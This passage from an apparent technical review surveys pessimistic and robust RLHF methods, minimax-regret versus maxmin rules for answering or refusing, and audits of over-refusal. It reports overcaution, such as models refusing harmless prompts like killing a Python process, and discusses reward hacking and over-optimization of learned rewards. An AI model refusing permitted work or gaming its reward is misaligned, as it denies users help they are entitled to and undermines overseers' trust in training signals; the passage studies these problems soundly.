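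The theorem is more useful for describing how errors shrink than for predicting their size. Its constant includes exp(2R), which is about 485 million when rewards span 10 points. Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best β from the data, although a default choice gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. They also assume that all the choices follow a single Bradley-Terry reward function, so the theorem applies to thin data but not to raters who want different things. For more general preferences, they prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with.

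Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, derive pessimistic objectives that are provably robust to over-optimization when the reward model or preference model is unreliable outside the data. A preference model predicts the winner of a comparison without scoring each answer. They also derive two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. It proves that pessimistic selection does better, but only in a deliberately simplified setting that it does not present as realistic.

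Pessimism about rewards may also allow developers to relax the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty was necessary to prevent reward hacking. With a pessimistic reward model, training without the penalty found good policies that the penalty would have ruled out because they were too far from the reference policy. This evidence suggests that a strong KL penalty is too cautious.

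### When the labels are wrong

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO, which penalises strong preferences on pairs with divided votes, by training the small model Phi-3-mini on 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model, Eurus-7B, supplied the true preferences. To simulate wrong labels, they flipped each preference with a probability of 30% or 60%. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answer better than the dataset's preferred one.

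| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

With clean labels, the most cautious DPO-PRO setting scored 3.4 points below DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, every DPO-PRO setting scored below DPO, and Dr. DPO scored highest. Dr. DPO is optimistic in the sense that it gives more weight to the comparisons that the policy already fits. DPO-PRO came out ahead only when 60% of the labels were flipped.

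In that last case, the labels favour the wrong answer on balance. A pair on which 90% of people prefer the first answer appears in the data with only 42% support for that answer. No pair can appear with more than 60% support for either answer, and at ρ = 0.1 DPO-PRO ignores every pair between 35% and 65%, so it ignores the whole dataset. The policy that minimises its loss is therefore the model it started from. Ignoring misleading data is sensible, but discarding the dataset would have worked as well.

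How much pessimistic training hurts performance on clean data also depends on the judge. With Eurus-7B as the judge and clean labels, the mildest setting scored 32.6%, against 29.8% for DPO, while ρ = 0.1 still scored lower than DPO, at 27.2%.

The public health task is harder to interpret. The language model writes a reward function from a health worker's priorities, and that function determines which mothers in a phone-based programme receive a limited number of live calls. In their first version, with Llama 3 8B and ρ = 0.1, Kim and colleagues found that DPO-PRO did much worse than DPO on unflipped labels, winning 35% of comparisons while DPO won 55%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 64% and DPO 45%.

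In a later version, Kim and colleagues used Phi-3-mini and also scored the call schedules with human-designed reward functions. DPO-PRO now beat DPO on unflipped labels too, by 6% at ρ = 0.3. Flipping labels raised the score of every fine-tuned model, including those trained with plain DPO. The team suggests that the original labels, which came from repeated GPT-4o-mini judgements, were already noisy, and that the extra noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns. If so, DPO-PRO's gain on unflipped labels doesn't show that caution is harmless when the data are good.

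The example outputs partly illustrate this caution. When asked to prioritise midday calls, the model trained with plain DPO gave most weight to the 10:30 to 12:30 slot, while the DPO-PRO model counted only the 12:30 to 3:00 slot. The DPO-PRO model read the ambiguous instruction more narrowly, which is safer only if the health worker meant it that way.

### When the users differ from the raters

Xu and colleagues simulated a change in what people want by training GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded one emotion, fear, and then evaluating it on mixtures with more and more weight on anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training, and its score dropped as the two diverged. KLDPO and WDPO, the team's robust versions of DPO, stayed roughly level. These more cautious methods scored slightly lower than DPO when preferences stayed the same, but higher when they changed.

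Their results on larger models look more impressive but are less convincing. On Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 62% to as much as 75% and the mathematics score from 3% to as much as 24%, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 44% to about 35%. The 3% mathematics score suggests that something had gone wrong with the DPO run. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, later trained the same base model with ordinary DPO on different data and got 75.4% for instruction-following and 19.5% for mathematics. Much of KLDPO's advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline.

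The 8B runs also used extreme settings. KLDPO weights each comparison by exp(loss/τ), and these runs set τ to 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets nearly 500 million times its weight, so training depends almost entirely on the comparisons that the policy fits worst.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) studied changes in the prompts. Their adversary may shift a share ρ of the training weight from some comparisons to others. They trained Gemma-2B on one collection of feedback and tested it on others. The table shows accuracy at choosing the better of two answers.

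| ρ | Reward model, new data | DPO, same data source | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

A mild robustness setting improved the reward model by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. At a strong setting, ρ = 1, the reward model did no better than chance. DPO still worked at much stronger settings, and its accuracy rose even on data from the same source as its training set, where guarding against a shift in the data should have lowered accuracy. Robust training probably helps there for some other reason, perhaps because it concentrates on difficult comparisons. Mandal and colleagues could not explain why their robust models improved most on reasoning.

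*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) instead trains the policy to match a family of reward models, at least one of which should approximate people's preferences reasonably well. This improved robustness when the preference labels came from a shifted distribution. Mandal and colleagues object that it is unclear how a developer should choose the family. Choosing the ambiguity set in maxmin expected utility presents the same difficulty.

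TPO, Jian and Yang's robust version of DPO, has separate settings for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the labels. Its label setting allows an adversary to flip a fixed share of the labels, so unlike DPO-PRO it remains cautious when each pair has only one vote. On an emotion benchmark with Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO compared with DPO as follows:

| Test data | DPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
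|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 85.1% |
| All three shifts at once | 82.6% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 79.9% |

Pessimistic training did not reduce performance on unshifted data, and it modestly improved results on general benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following rose from 75.4% to 79.6% when the adversary could flip 0.5% of the labels, but only to 77.5% when it could flip 1%. When attackers reversed training labels at random, a method designed for random errors did best. TPO outperformed all the other methods only when attackers reversed many of the most clear-cut pairs.

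Jian and Yang also tested WDPO independently. It beat DPO on the shifted data with Qwen2.5-0.5B, but with Llama 3.2 1B its average accuracy was lower than DPO's under every kind of shift. Because the result differed between these two small models, WDPO's advantage is not yet dependable.

### What holds across the experiments

The most consistent benefit of pessimism is fewer bad outcomes, with little change in the average. Banerjee and colleagues found equal average rewards and fewer failures, and TPO improved the worst-served group by seven points on unshifted data while the average stayed the same. This fits economic theory, in which an ambiguity-averse agent gives up some expected value for protection against being wrong. A developer who looks only at average scores could easily miss this benefit.

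Strongly pessimistic settings are risky, and the right strength depends on the problem. In DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 was too cautious for UltraFeedback with 30% of its labels flipped, but it helped on the first version of the public health task with the same share flipped. The experimenters could see this because they had created the errors themselves and knew the true preferences. A developer with real ratings knows neither the errors nor the true preferences, and can tune the setting only on data that resemble future use, which ambiguity makes hard to get.

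None of these experiments tested the methods on people who disagreed. In most of them, a reward model or another language model supplied the labels, the final verdicts or both. This makes large experiments affordable, but it replaces a population with one fairly consistent judge, and the experiments then artificially add random label flips or a change of target. A method that handles flipped labels well may do badly with a minority whose labels correctly reflect its own members' preferences.

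The largest model in the experiments with published figures here had 8 billion parameters, and several had 1 billion or fewer. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies over-optimize about as much as smaller ones, which suggests that the problem does not go away with size. Whether the remedies still work on much larger models is an open question.

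## Should a model guard against the worst outcome or the largest regret?

Maxmin ranks responses only by their worst results. If the probability that the question about cleaning products is benign could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, a maxmin model refuses, and it would refuse even if a full answer to a benign request were worth 1,000 points. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage defends minimax regret, a rule that also counts missed benefits. An option's regret in a given state is the value of the best option in that state minus the option's own value. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

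| Response | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Largest regret | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 7 | 7 | −6 |
| Partial answer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Refusal | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Under the regret rule, the partial answer ranks first and the refusal last, because refusing a benign request loses 9 points. Refusal would rank first only if the full and partial answers were both worth less than −8 in the harmful case, whereas under maxmin it ranks first as soon as both are worth less than 1.

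Randomizing among these three responses did not help under maxmin, but it reduces the largest expected regret. A model that gives a full answer 30% of the time and a partial answer 70% of the time has an expected regret of 2.8 whether the request is benign or harmful.

If the probability that a request is benign ranges from 50% to 90%, maxmin selects the partial answer, but minimax regret selects the full one. At 50%, the partial answer is the best response, and the full answer is worth 1 point less. At 90%, the partial answer is worth 3 points less than the full one. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret with a set of probabilities, in which people anticipate the regret they will feel once they know the true state. That version also favours the full answer, but only narrowly, since its largest expected regret is 3.5 points,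 compared with 3.7 for the partial answer.

### What regret gets right

Savage's main argument is that maxmin can make evidence worthless. He imagines someone deciding whether to use a ladder that might be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one loses 1 point, using a defective ladder loses 10, and using a sound one gains 1. Under maxmin, the person throws the ladder away whatever any test shows. According to slides from cemmap, a London econometrics research centre, Savage had already called maxmin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 and stressed that minimax regret was not.

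The same thing happens in the cleaning-product example. Suppose the model asks a clarifying question that lets it tell benign from harmful requests 95% of the time, then answers in full or refuses accordingly. This policy is worth 9.55 points if the request is benign and 0.65 if it is harmful. A maxmin model that considers the full range would refuse everyone instead, since a refusal guarantees 1 point. The policy's largest regret is only 0.45, so a regret-minimizing model would ask the question and act on the reply.

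Regret also suits preference data because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each candidate reward function includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Adding 10 points to the rewards for all three responses in the harmful case would leave every predicted comparison unchanged, but the maxmin model would switch from refusing to giving the partial answer. The regrets would stay the same because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, as it does in AdvPO.

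Savage did not think minimax regret was always sensible. His example was an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, which almost anyone in 1954 would have turned down. Under minimax regret, one would flip a coin to decide whether to take it, because the rule does not depend on how likely the event is. He thought the rule acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk, which is often the case when observations are easy to obtain. Asking the clarifying question meets that condition, but choosing among the original three responses hardly does. In his 1971 preface to the revised edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

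### An unwanted option can change the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret, from the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects.

Suppose the model could also give a detailed answer with exact quantities, worth 14 if the request is benign and −30 if it is harmful. A neutral model would reject this option because, with an 80% chance that the request is benign, its expected value is 5.2, compared with 6.8 for the ordinary full answer. A maxmin model would also reject it, as would a regret-minimizing model, because its largest regret is 31. But adding the option raises the best available value in the benign case from 10 to 14.

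| Response | Largest regret without the detailed answer | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 7 | 7 |
| Partial answer | 4 | 8 |
| Refusal | 9 | 13 |
| Detailed answer | – | 31 |

Merely making a more dangerous answer available has made the model less cautious. It now answers in full instead of in part. If it may randomize, the share of full answers rises from 30% to 70%.

Savage compares this to a shopper who is about to buy chicken, notices that the butcher also has geese, and therefore asks for duck. He agrees that such behavior would be absurd in a rule meant to find the best option, but defends the rule as only a rule of thumb for people too unsure of their own probabilities to say which option is best. He adds that anyone who ranks options consistently and respects the sure-thing principle is, in practice, already using probabilities. Maxmin ranks options consistently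 but violates the sure-thing principle.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats these reversals as a way to detect ambiguity. If a person trusts a single probability distribution, ranking options by expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, and adding an option doesn't change how the existing ones rank. A reversal therefore indicates that the person isn't relying on a single distribution.

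This defends the theory better than it helps a developer. A shopper can see what the butcher has, but a language model can write almost any text, so somebody has to decide which answers count as available. Excluding the detailed answer because the model should never give it would make the rule choose the partial answer again, but the rule itself does not determine whether to exclude it.

### A budget for errors in the reward

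*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) turns minimax regret into a training method called DRRO. It compares DRRO with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which applies maxmin to the same set of possible rewards.

The set starts from the learned rewards r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ of all possible answers to one prompt. An adversary may replace them with any rewards s₁, …, sₙ that satisfy

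|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ δ

The budget δ is the total error the developer allows for on that prompt. Wang and colleagues derive this set from a larger set of distributions of reward functions, because users differ. (The Wasserstein distance in the title measures how much change it takes to turn one distribution into another.) Expected reward depends only on the average of such a distribution, so the larger set reduces to possible errors in the average. An answer that half of users love and half hate therefore counts the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent, if the averages are equal.

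Under DRO, the adversary does the most damage by spending its whole budget on lowering the reward of the policy's most common answer. If π₁, …, πₙ are the probabilities of the answers, the worst-case value is

Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ × max πᵢ

Under DRRO, the adversary spends the budget on raising the reward of a single answer. If it picks answer i, a policy that always gave this answer would earn r̂ᵢ + δ, while the actual policy gains only δπᵢ from the change. The regret is then r̂ᵢ + δ − δπᵢ − Σ πⱼr̂ⱼ, so the adversary picks the answer with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, and the largest regret is

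δ + max (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πⱼr̂ⱼ

The answers that matter most are those that score well but that the policy seldom gives.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy follows a "water-filling" rule. Each answer except the top-scoring one gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its reward r̂ᵢ is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. The first candidate for t is the value that rewards exceed by a total of δ. If the gaps between the top reward and the other rewards above t add up to at most δ, this t is the threshold. Otherwise, t increases until enough answers drop out.

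Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2. At a threshold of t = 1.5, the first two rewards exceed the threshold by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the budget. The second reward is 1 below the first, which is within the budget, so the threshold stays at 1.5. The first answer gets a probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, the second gets 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the third gets 0. DRO instead splits the probability equally between the first two.

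| Probabilities | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 (DRRO) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 (DRO) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

DRO's penalty is δ times the largest probability, whichever answer has it. Giving the second answer three quarters of the time would therefore carry the same penalty as giving the first that often. The learned rewards determine which answers DRO includes, but it can always give the best and worst of those equal shares. DRRO keeps the ranking because its adversary has to make another answer look better than the policy's. The second answer needs only a 1-point error to catch up with the first, so it is worth some protection. The third would need a 3-point error, which exceeds the budget.

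The two rules also respond differently as the budget grows:

| δ | DRO | DRRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 4 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 62%, 38%, 0% |
| 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 37%, 17% |
| 40 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 37%, 34%, 29% |

DRO jumps to an even split between two answers just above δ = 1, and among three just above δ = 5. DRRO starts to include each new answer at the same values of δ but raises its share gradually, so a small mistake in setting δ does less harm.

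Neither rule hedges when the top answer's score leads the next by more than the budget δ. If the reward model mistakenly scores a bad answer far above the rest, as can happen in over-optimization, both rules give that answer every time if its lead exceeds δ.

### When the learned ranking is right

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards rank the answers in the same order as the true rewards, DRRO's policy has at least as high a true value as DRO's for the same δ, even if the learned scores themselves are wrong. The proof shows that DRRO puts at least as much total probability as DRO on the top k answers, for every k. If the true rewards in the example are also 3, 2 and 0, DRRO's policy has a true value of 2.75 and DRO's has 2.5.

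The theorem's condition, that the learned ranking is right, removes much of the problem that caution is meant to solve. The best policy is then always to give the top answer, which here earns 3, and any hedging loses reward. The theorem shows that DRRO loses less than DRO in this case, but DRRO can do worse when the ranking is wrong. If the first two answers' true rewards are 2 and 3, DRO still earns 2.5, but DRRO earns only 2.25.

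A second comparison, which does not assume that the ranking is right, bounds how far each policy can fall short of the best policy near the starting model. DRO's bound grows as that best policy relies more on answers that the preference data rarely cover. DRRO's bound depends on the difference between the best policy and others that might plausibly be best, so any reliance they share on such answers cancels out. DRRO's bound is therefore smaller when the plausible policies are similar, but it can be larger than DRO's if one of them relies heavily on poorly covered answers.

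### From the formula to a trained model

A prompt has too many possible answers to list, so the training method works with samples. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, 16 in these experiments, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DRRO adds a bonus to the learned reward before GRPO compares the answers. In the "hard" version, the whole bonus goes to the sampled answer with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. The "soft" version spreads it over the group in proportion to exp[(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ], adjusted for sampling, and a higher τ spreads it more evenly. Either version adds negligible computation.

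Most pessimistic methods so far lower uncertain rewards, whereas DRRO raises the rewards of strong answers that the policy underweights. This keeps training from dropping close competitors too soon.

Wang and colleagues also use a "dynamic" budget, which grows with the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, because they expect the reward model to become less reliable as the policy moves away. The budget therefore grows as answers become less familiar, but not as raters disagree more, so two equally distant policies get the same δ even if only one is answering questions that divide people.

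### What the experiment found

The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. One reward model supplied the training scores, and a larger one evaluated the results. The two agreed on the better answer in 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows each method's largest improvement over the starting model in the evaluator's score, along with the training score and KL divergence at that point.

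| Method | Peak evaluator score | Training score at peak | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft and dynamic | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

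PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older standard algorithm for RLHF. BSPO discourages answers unlike those in the training data, and InfoRM penalises unusual answers using a second reward model.

DRO came last, well below GRPO and PPO, which have no protection against reward errors. It had moved about as far from the starting model as soft DRRO, and their training scores were within 0.02 of each other, but its evaluator score was little more than half of soft DRRO's. This is the best evidence here that guarding against the worst value can be too pessimistic.

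The evidence that guarding against regret improves on ordinary training is weaker. Hard DRRO, the most direct translation of the theory, scored below both GRPO and PPO. Only the version with the soft bonus and the growing budget beat them. Wang and colleagues chose that version's settings from a grid that included 20 combinations of budget and τ, and they used the evaluator's model to tune them, so the final score may overstate the method's performance. The table of peaks also omits the spread across the five seeds, which makes the 0.16 lead over GRPO hard to judge.

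Both ensembles did worse than GRPO with a single reward model, although subtracting the variance worked slightly better than averaging. All five ensemble members learned from the same evaluator-labelled comparisons as the single model, but they started as small general-purpose networks such as DistilBERT. The single model had 184 million parameters and was already a working reward model before that training. The ensembles may have scored badly because their members were weaker, so this comparison doesn't settle whether combining reward models helps.

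Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with better and worse reward models. When the reward model used for training agreed with the evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed similarly, since there was little error to guard against. When it agreed on 73.6%, over-optimization was most visible and the methods differed more. DRRO's advantage was clearest in the main experiment, where the reward model was informative but imperfect.

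As in most of the earlier experiments, a model rather than people gave the final verdicts. Picking each method's peak requires an evaluator that a developer would not normally have, and all the methods could get worse after moving too far from the starting model. It is unknown whether the ranking would hold for a much larger model or with human judges.

### A large budget is not ordinary caution

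As δ grows, DRRO's policy approaches equal probability for every answer. In the running example, the learned rewards are 6.8 for the full answer, 4.8 for the partial answer and 1 for the refusal. If the request is harmful, the full answer's reward is 12.8 points lower and the partial answer's is 4.8 lower, so a budget of 17.6 is just enough to allow for that case. With this budget, DRRO gives the full answer 48% of the time, the partial answer 37% and the refusal 15%. DRO gives each a third of the time. If the request is harmful, the average reward is about −2.7 under DRRO and −1.7 under DRO, whereas a refusal would earn 1.

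DRO also ends up at an even split, so regret is not the cause. The cause is the ambiguity set, which allows an equally large error in any response's reward, including the refusal's, and leaves out the fact that the full and partial answers become worse together. When the rules are applied to the two readings of the request, as at the start of this section, minimax regret gives the full answer 30% of the time and never refuses, while maxmin always refuses. With the budget of 17.6, both rules give all three responses.

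A real language model has far more than three possible answers, and most of them are nonsense, so a uniform policy would be useless. Training on sampled answers makes a uniform policy unlikely, because only answers the model has just written can receive the bonus. But raising δ still makes the model's behaviour more varied, which makes the model safer only if the answers it shifts towards are safer than the ones it already gives.

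## What does too much caution cost, and does refusing more make a model safer?

The running example assumed that refusing was worth 1 point whether the request was benign or harmful. An adversary can't lower a value that never changes, so refusal looked safe and a sufficiently cautious model chose it. But refusing a benign request can cause harm. Someone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas in order to avoid an accident may have the accident if the model won't answer.

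### When refusal is the safe option

Suppose a benign user loses 3 points when the model refuses, and refusing a harmful request is still worth 1. The last column uses multiplier preferences at θ = 0.5, where the model previously refused.

| Response | Value if benign | Value if harmful | Worst case, 50% to 90% benign | Worst case, 0% to 100% benign | Value at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | −6 | 2 | −6 | −5.2 |
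| Partial answer | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | −3 | 1 | −2.6 | −3 | −2.9 |

The partial answer now has the highest value in all three columns on the right. No range that includes the 80% estimate would make a maxmin model prefer the refusal, and no value of θ would make a model with multiplier preferences prefer it. A much smaller loss from refusing a benign user would also change the maxmin choice. Over the full range, the partial answer's worst value is 0, so a maxmin model prefers it as soon as the refusal's value to a benign user drops below 0.

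Refusing is still somewhat useful as a hedge because it remains the best response to a harmful request. If the maxmin model may randomize, it refuses 60% of the time and gives the partial answer otherwise, which raises its worst expected value over the full range of probabilities from 0 to 0.6. But asking a clarifying question has also become more valuable. A question that separates the two kinds of request 95% of the time now earns an average of 9.35 points if the request is benign and 0.65 if it is harmful. When a refusal guaranteed 1 point, the maxmin model had no reason to ask, but asking now has a better worst case than any of the three immediate responses or the randomized mix.

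The variance penalty is an exception. When θ is below about 0.23, it selects the refusal because the refusal's two values are closer together than the partial answer's. It does so even though the refusal can lose 3 points and the partial answer is never worth less than 0.

An ambiguity-averse objective therefore favours refusal mainly when the developer treats the value of refusing as known. A developer can do this on purpose by giving every refusal the same fixed score. It can also happen by accident, because refusals resemble one another. Reward models trained on many refusals will probably agree on their score, so a penalty for disagreement will lower the scores of other answers while barely changing those of refusals. But the models agree only about what raters thought of refusals, and raters rarely need the answer themselves, so their scores may not reflect the harm to a user who does.

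### Do models that refuse more comply less with harmful requests?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with public weights on four sets of test prompts. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts of similar form, ToxiGen contains hate speech about various groups, and BOLD contains mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. A larger language model sorted about 7.1 million responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers.

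The audit measures a model's over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts it refuses, and its harmful compliance rate, which is the share of toxic prompts it answers unsafely. The OR-Bench results show that a model can do badly on both.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
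| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Qwen-2.5-7B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B and gave harmful answers no more often. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten toxic prompts. Across all the models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of unsafe answers was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests.

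That conclusion is too strong because it depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.38, a moderate tendency for models that refuse more to comply with fewer harmful requests. (The results list 22 models, one more than the paper counts, so 21 remain.) With so few models, this correlation could still be due to chance, and it would leave most of the variation in harmful compliance unexplained.

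Harmful compliance is also hard to measure. When a second judge labelled the same responses, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed most about answers that included disclaimers or gave only indirect help. Random errors of this kind pull a correlation towards zero, so the true link between over-refusal and harmful compliance may be stronger than the audit found. A human check did little to settle which judge was better. One of the researchers labelled 50 cases on which the judges disagreed, and reported agreeing with the first judge on 47 and with the second on 41. These figures can't both be right, because a human label can match at most one of two conflicting labels.

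### Why caution is not a single dial

Making a model more cautious can make it safer, even if refusal rates are a poor guide to safety across models. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so lowering the threshold blocks more of both. How bad this trade-off is depends on the gap between the two groups' average scores. The table measures that gap in standard deviations and assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

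| Gap between the groups | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cautious | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | Permissive | 7% | 31% |
| 4 | Cautious | 7% | 0.6% |
| 4 | Permissive | 0.6% | 7% |

Making a given model more cautious means it complies with fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. A model that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart makes fewer errors of both kinds. A comparison of many models mixes differences in caution with differences in accuracy, and their opposite effects on the correlation between the two error rates can easily cancel.

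The audit's figures imply a gap of 1.4 for Airavata, 3.3 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, 4.0 for Llama-3-8B and 5.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These estimates are rough because a model can also give a safe answer to a toxic prompt. DeepSeek-R1-7B and Llama-3-8B differ mostly in their thresholds. Airavata's main problem is telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To match Llama's 0.30% harmful compliance just by refusing more, it would have to refuse about 91% of harmless prompts.

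Models that start from the same pretrained network can differ considerably in safety after post-training, the fine-tuning that follows a model's first training on text. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B share a pretrained network, and both refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench. But DeepSeek-R1-32B gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of the toxic prompts, while Qwen-2.5-32B gave none. Measuring only refusals of harmless prompts would have missed this difference.

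An ambiguity attitude changes the threshold for answering, which is how likely a request must be to be benign before the model answers in full. Multiplier preferences, for example, raise this threshold, but they don't help the model estimate how likely the request is to be benign. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reports what looks like a shift in threshold. On tests of computer security requests in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

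### Refusals set off by wording

Models make many unnecessary refusals without weighing harm against benefit. In the audit, Llama-2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) on the grounds that it could not help harm a living being. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average for benign prompts. Over-refusal thus affects some users more than others, and they may be the people the safety training was meant to protect.

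*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces such refusals to the training examples. Safety training commonly pairs harmful requests with refusals. A harmful request also contains harmless wording, such as "can you help me", and the model learns to associate all of it with refusing. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely.

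Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its original safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the rewrites. Adding ordinary harmless examples, with 80% of the training weight, lowered the rate only to 71%. With this mixed training, the model refused looser paraphrases less often, and it refused 45% of the most distant ones. In another model, the harmless requests it refused were closer to the rewrites in internal representation than the requests it answered were.

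The team then paired the harmless rewrites with helpful answers and used them as training examples. The table compares this with adding Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, for the same Llama 3 version. GSM8K contains school math problems, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests.

| Training | GSM8K refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | SORRY-Bench requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
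| Before safety training | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Refusals plus about 22,000 Alpaca examples | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Refusals plus 248 matched examples | 1% | 59% | 8% |

A model that refuses school mathematics has learned almost nothing about harm. The matched examples fixed most of this problem with a modest loss of safety, which a uniform change in caution could hardly have done. But the model still refused 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The setup was also extreme, since the models had no safeguards to begin with, and the study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

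Reward models trained on the same examples could all learn that such wording deserves a refusal. Pessimistic training with a disagreement penalty would not correct this shared error, because its penalty applies only where the models disagree.

### Models that answer when they should ask

Models can also be too willing to answer. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The models gave substantive answers to between 58.0% and 98.8% of the prompts, when they should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred. Instructing the models to ask for clarification helped only GPT-4.1-mini.

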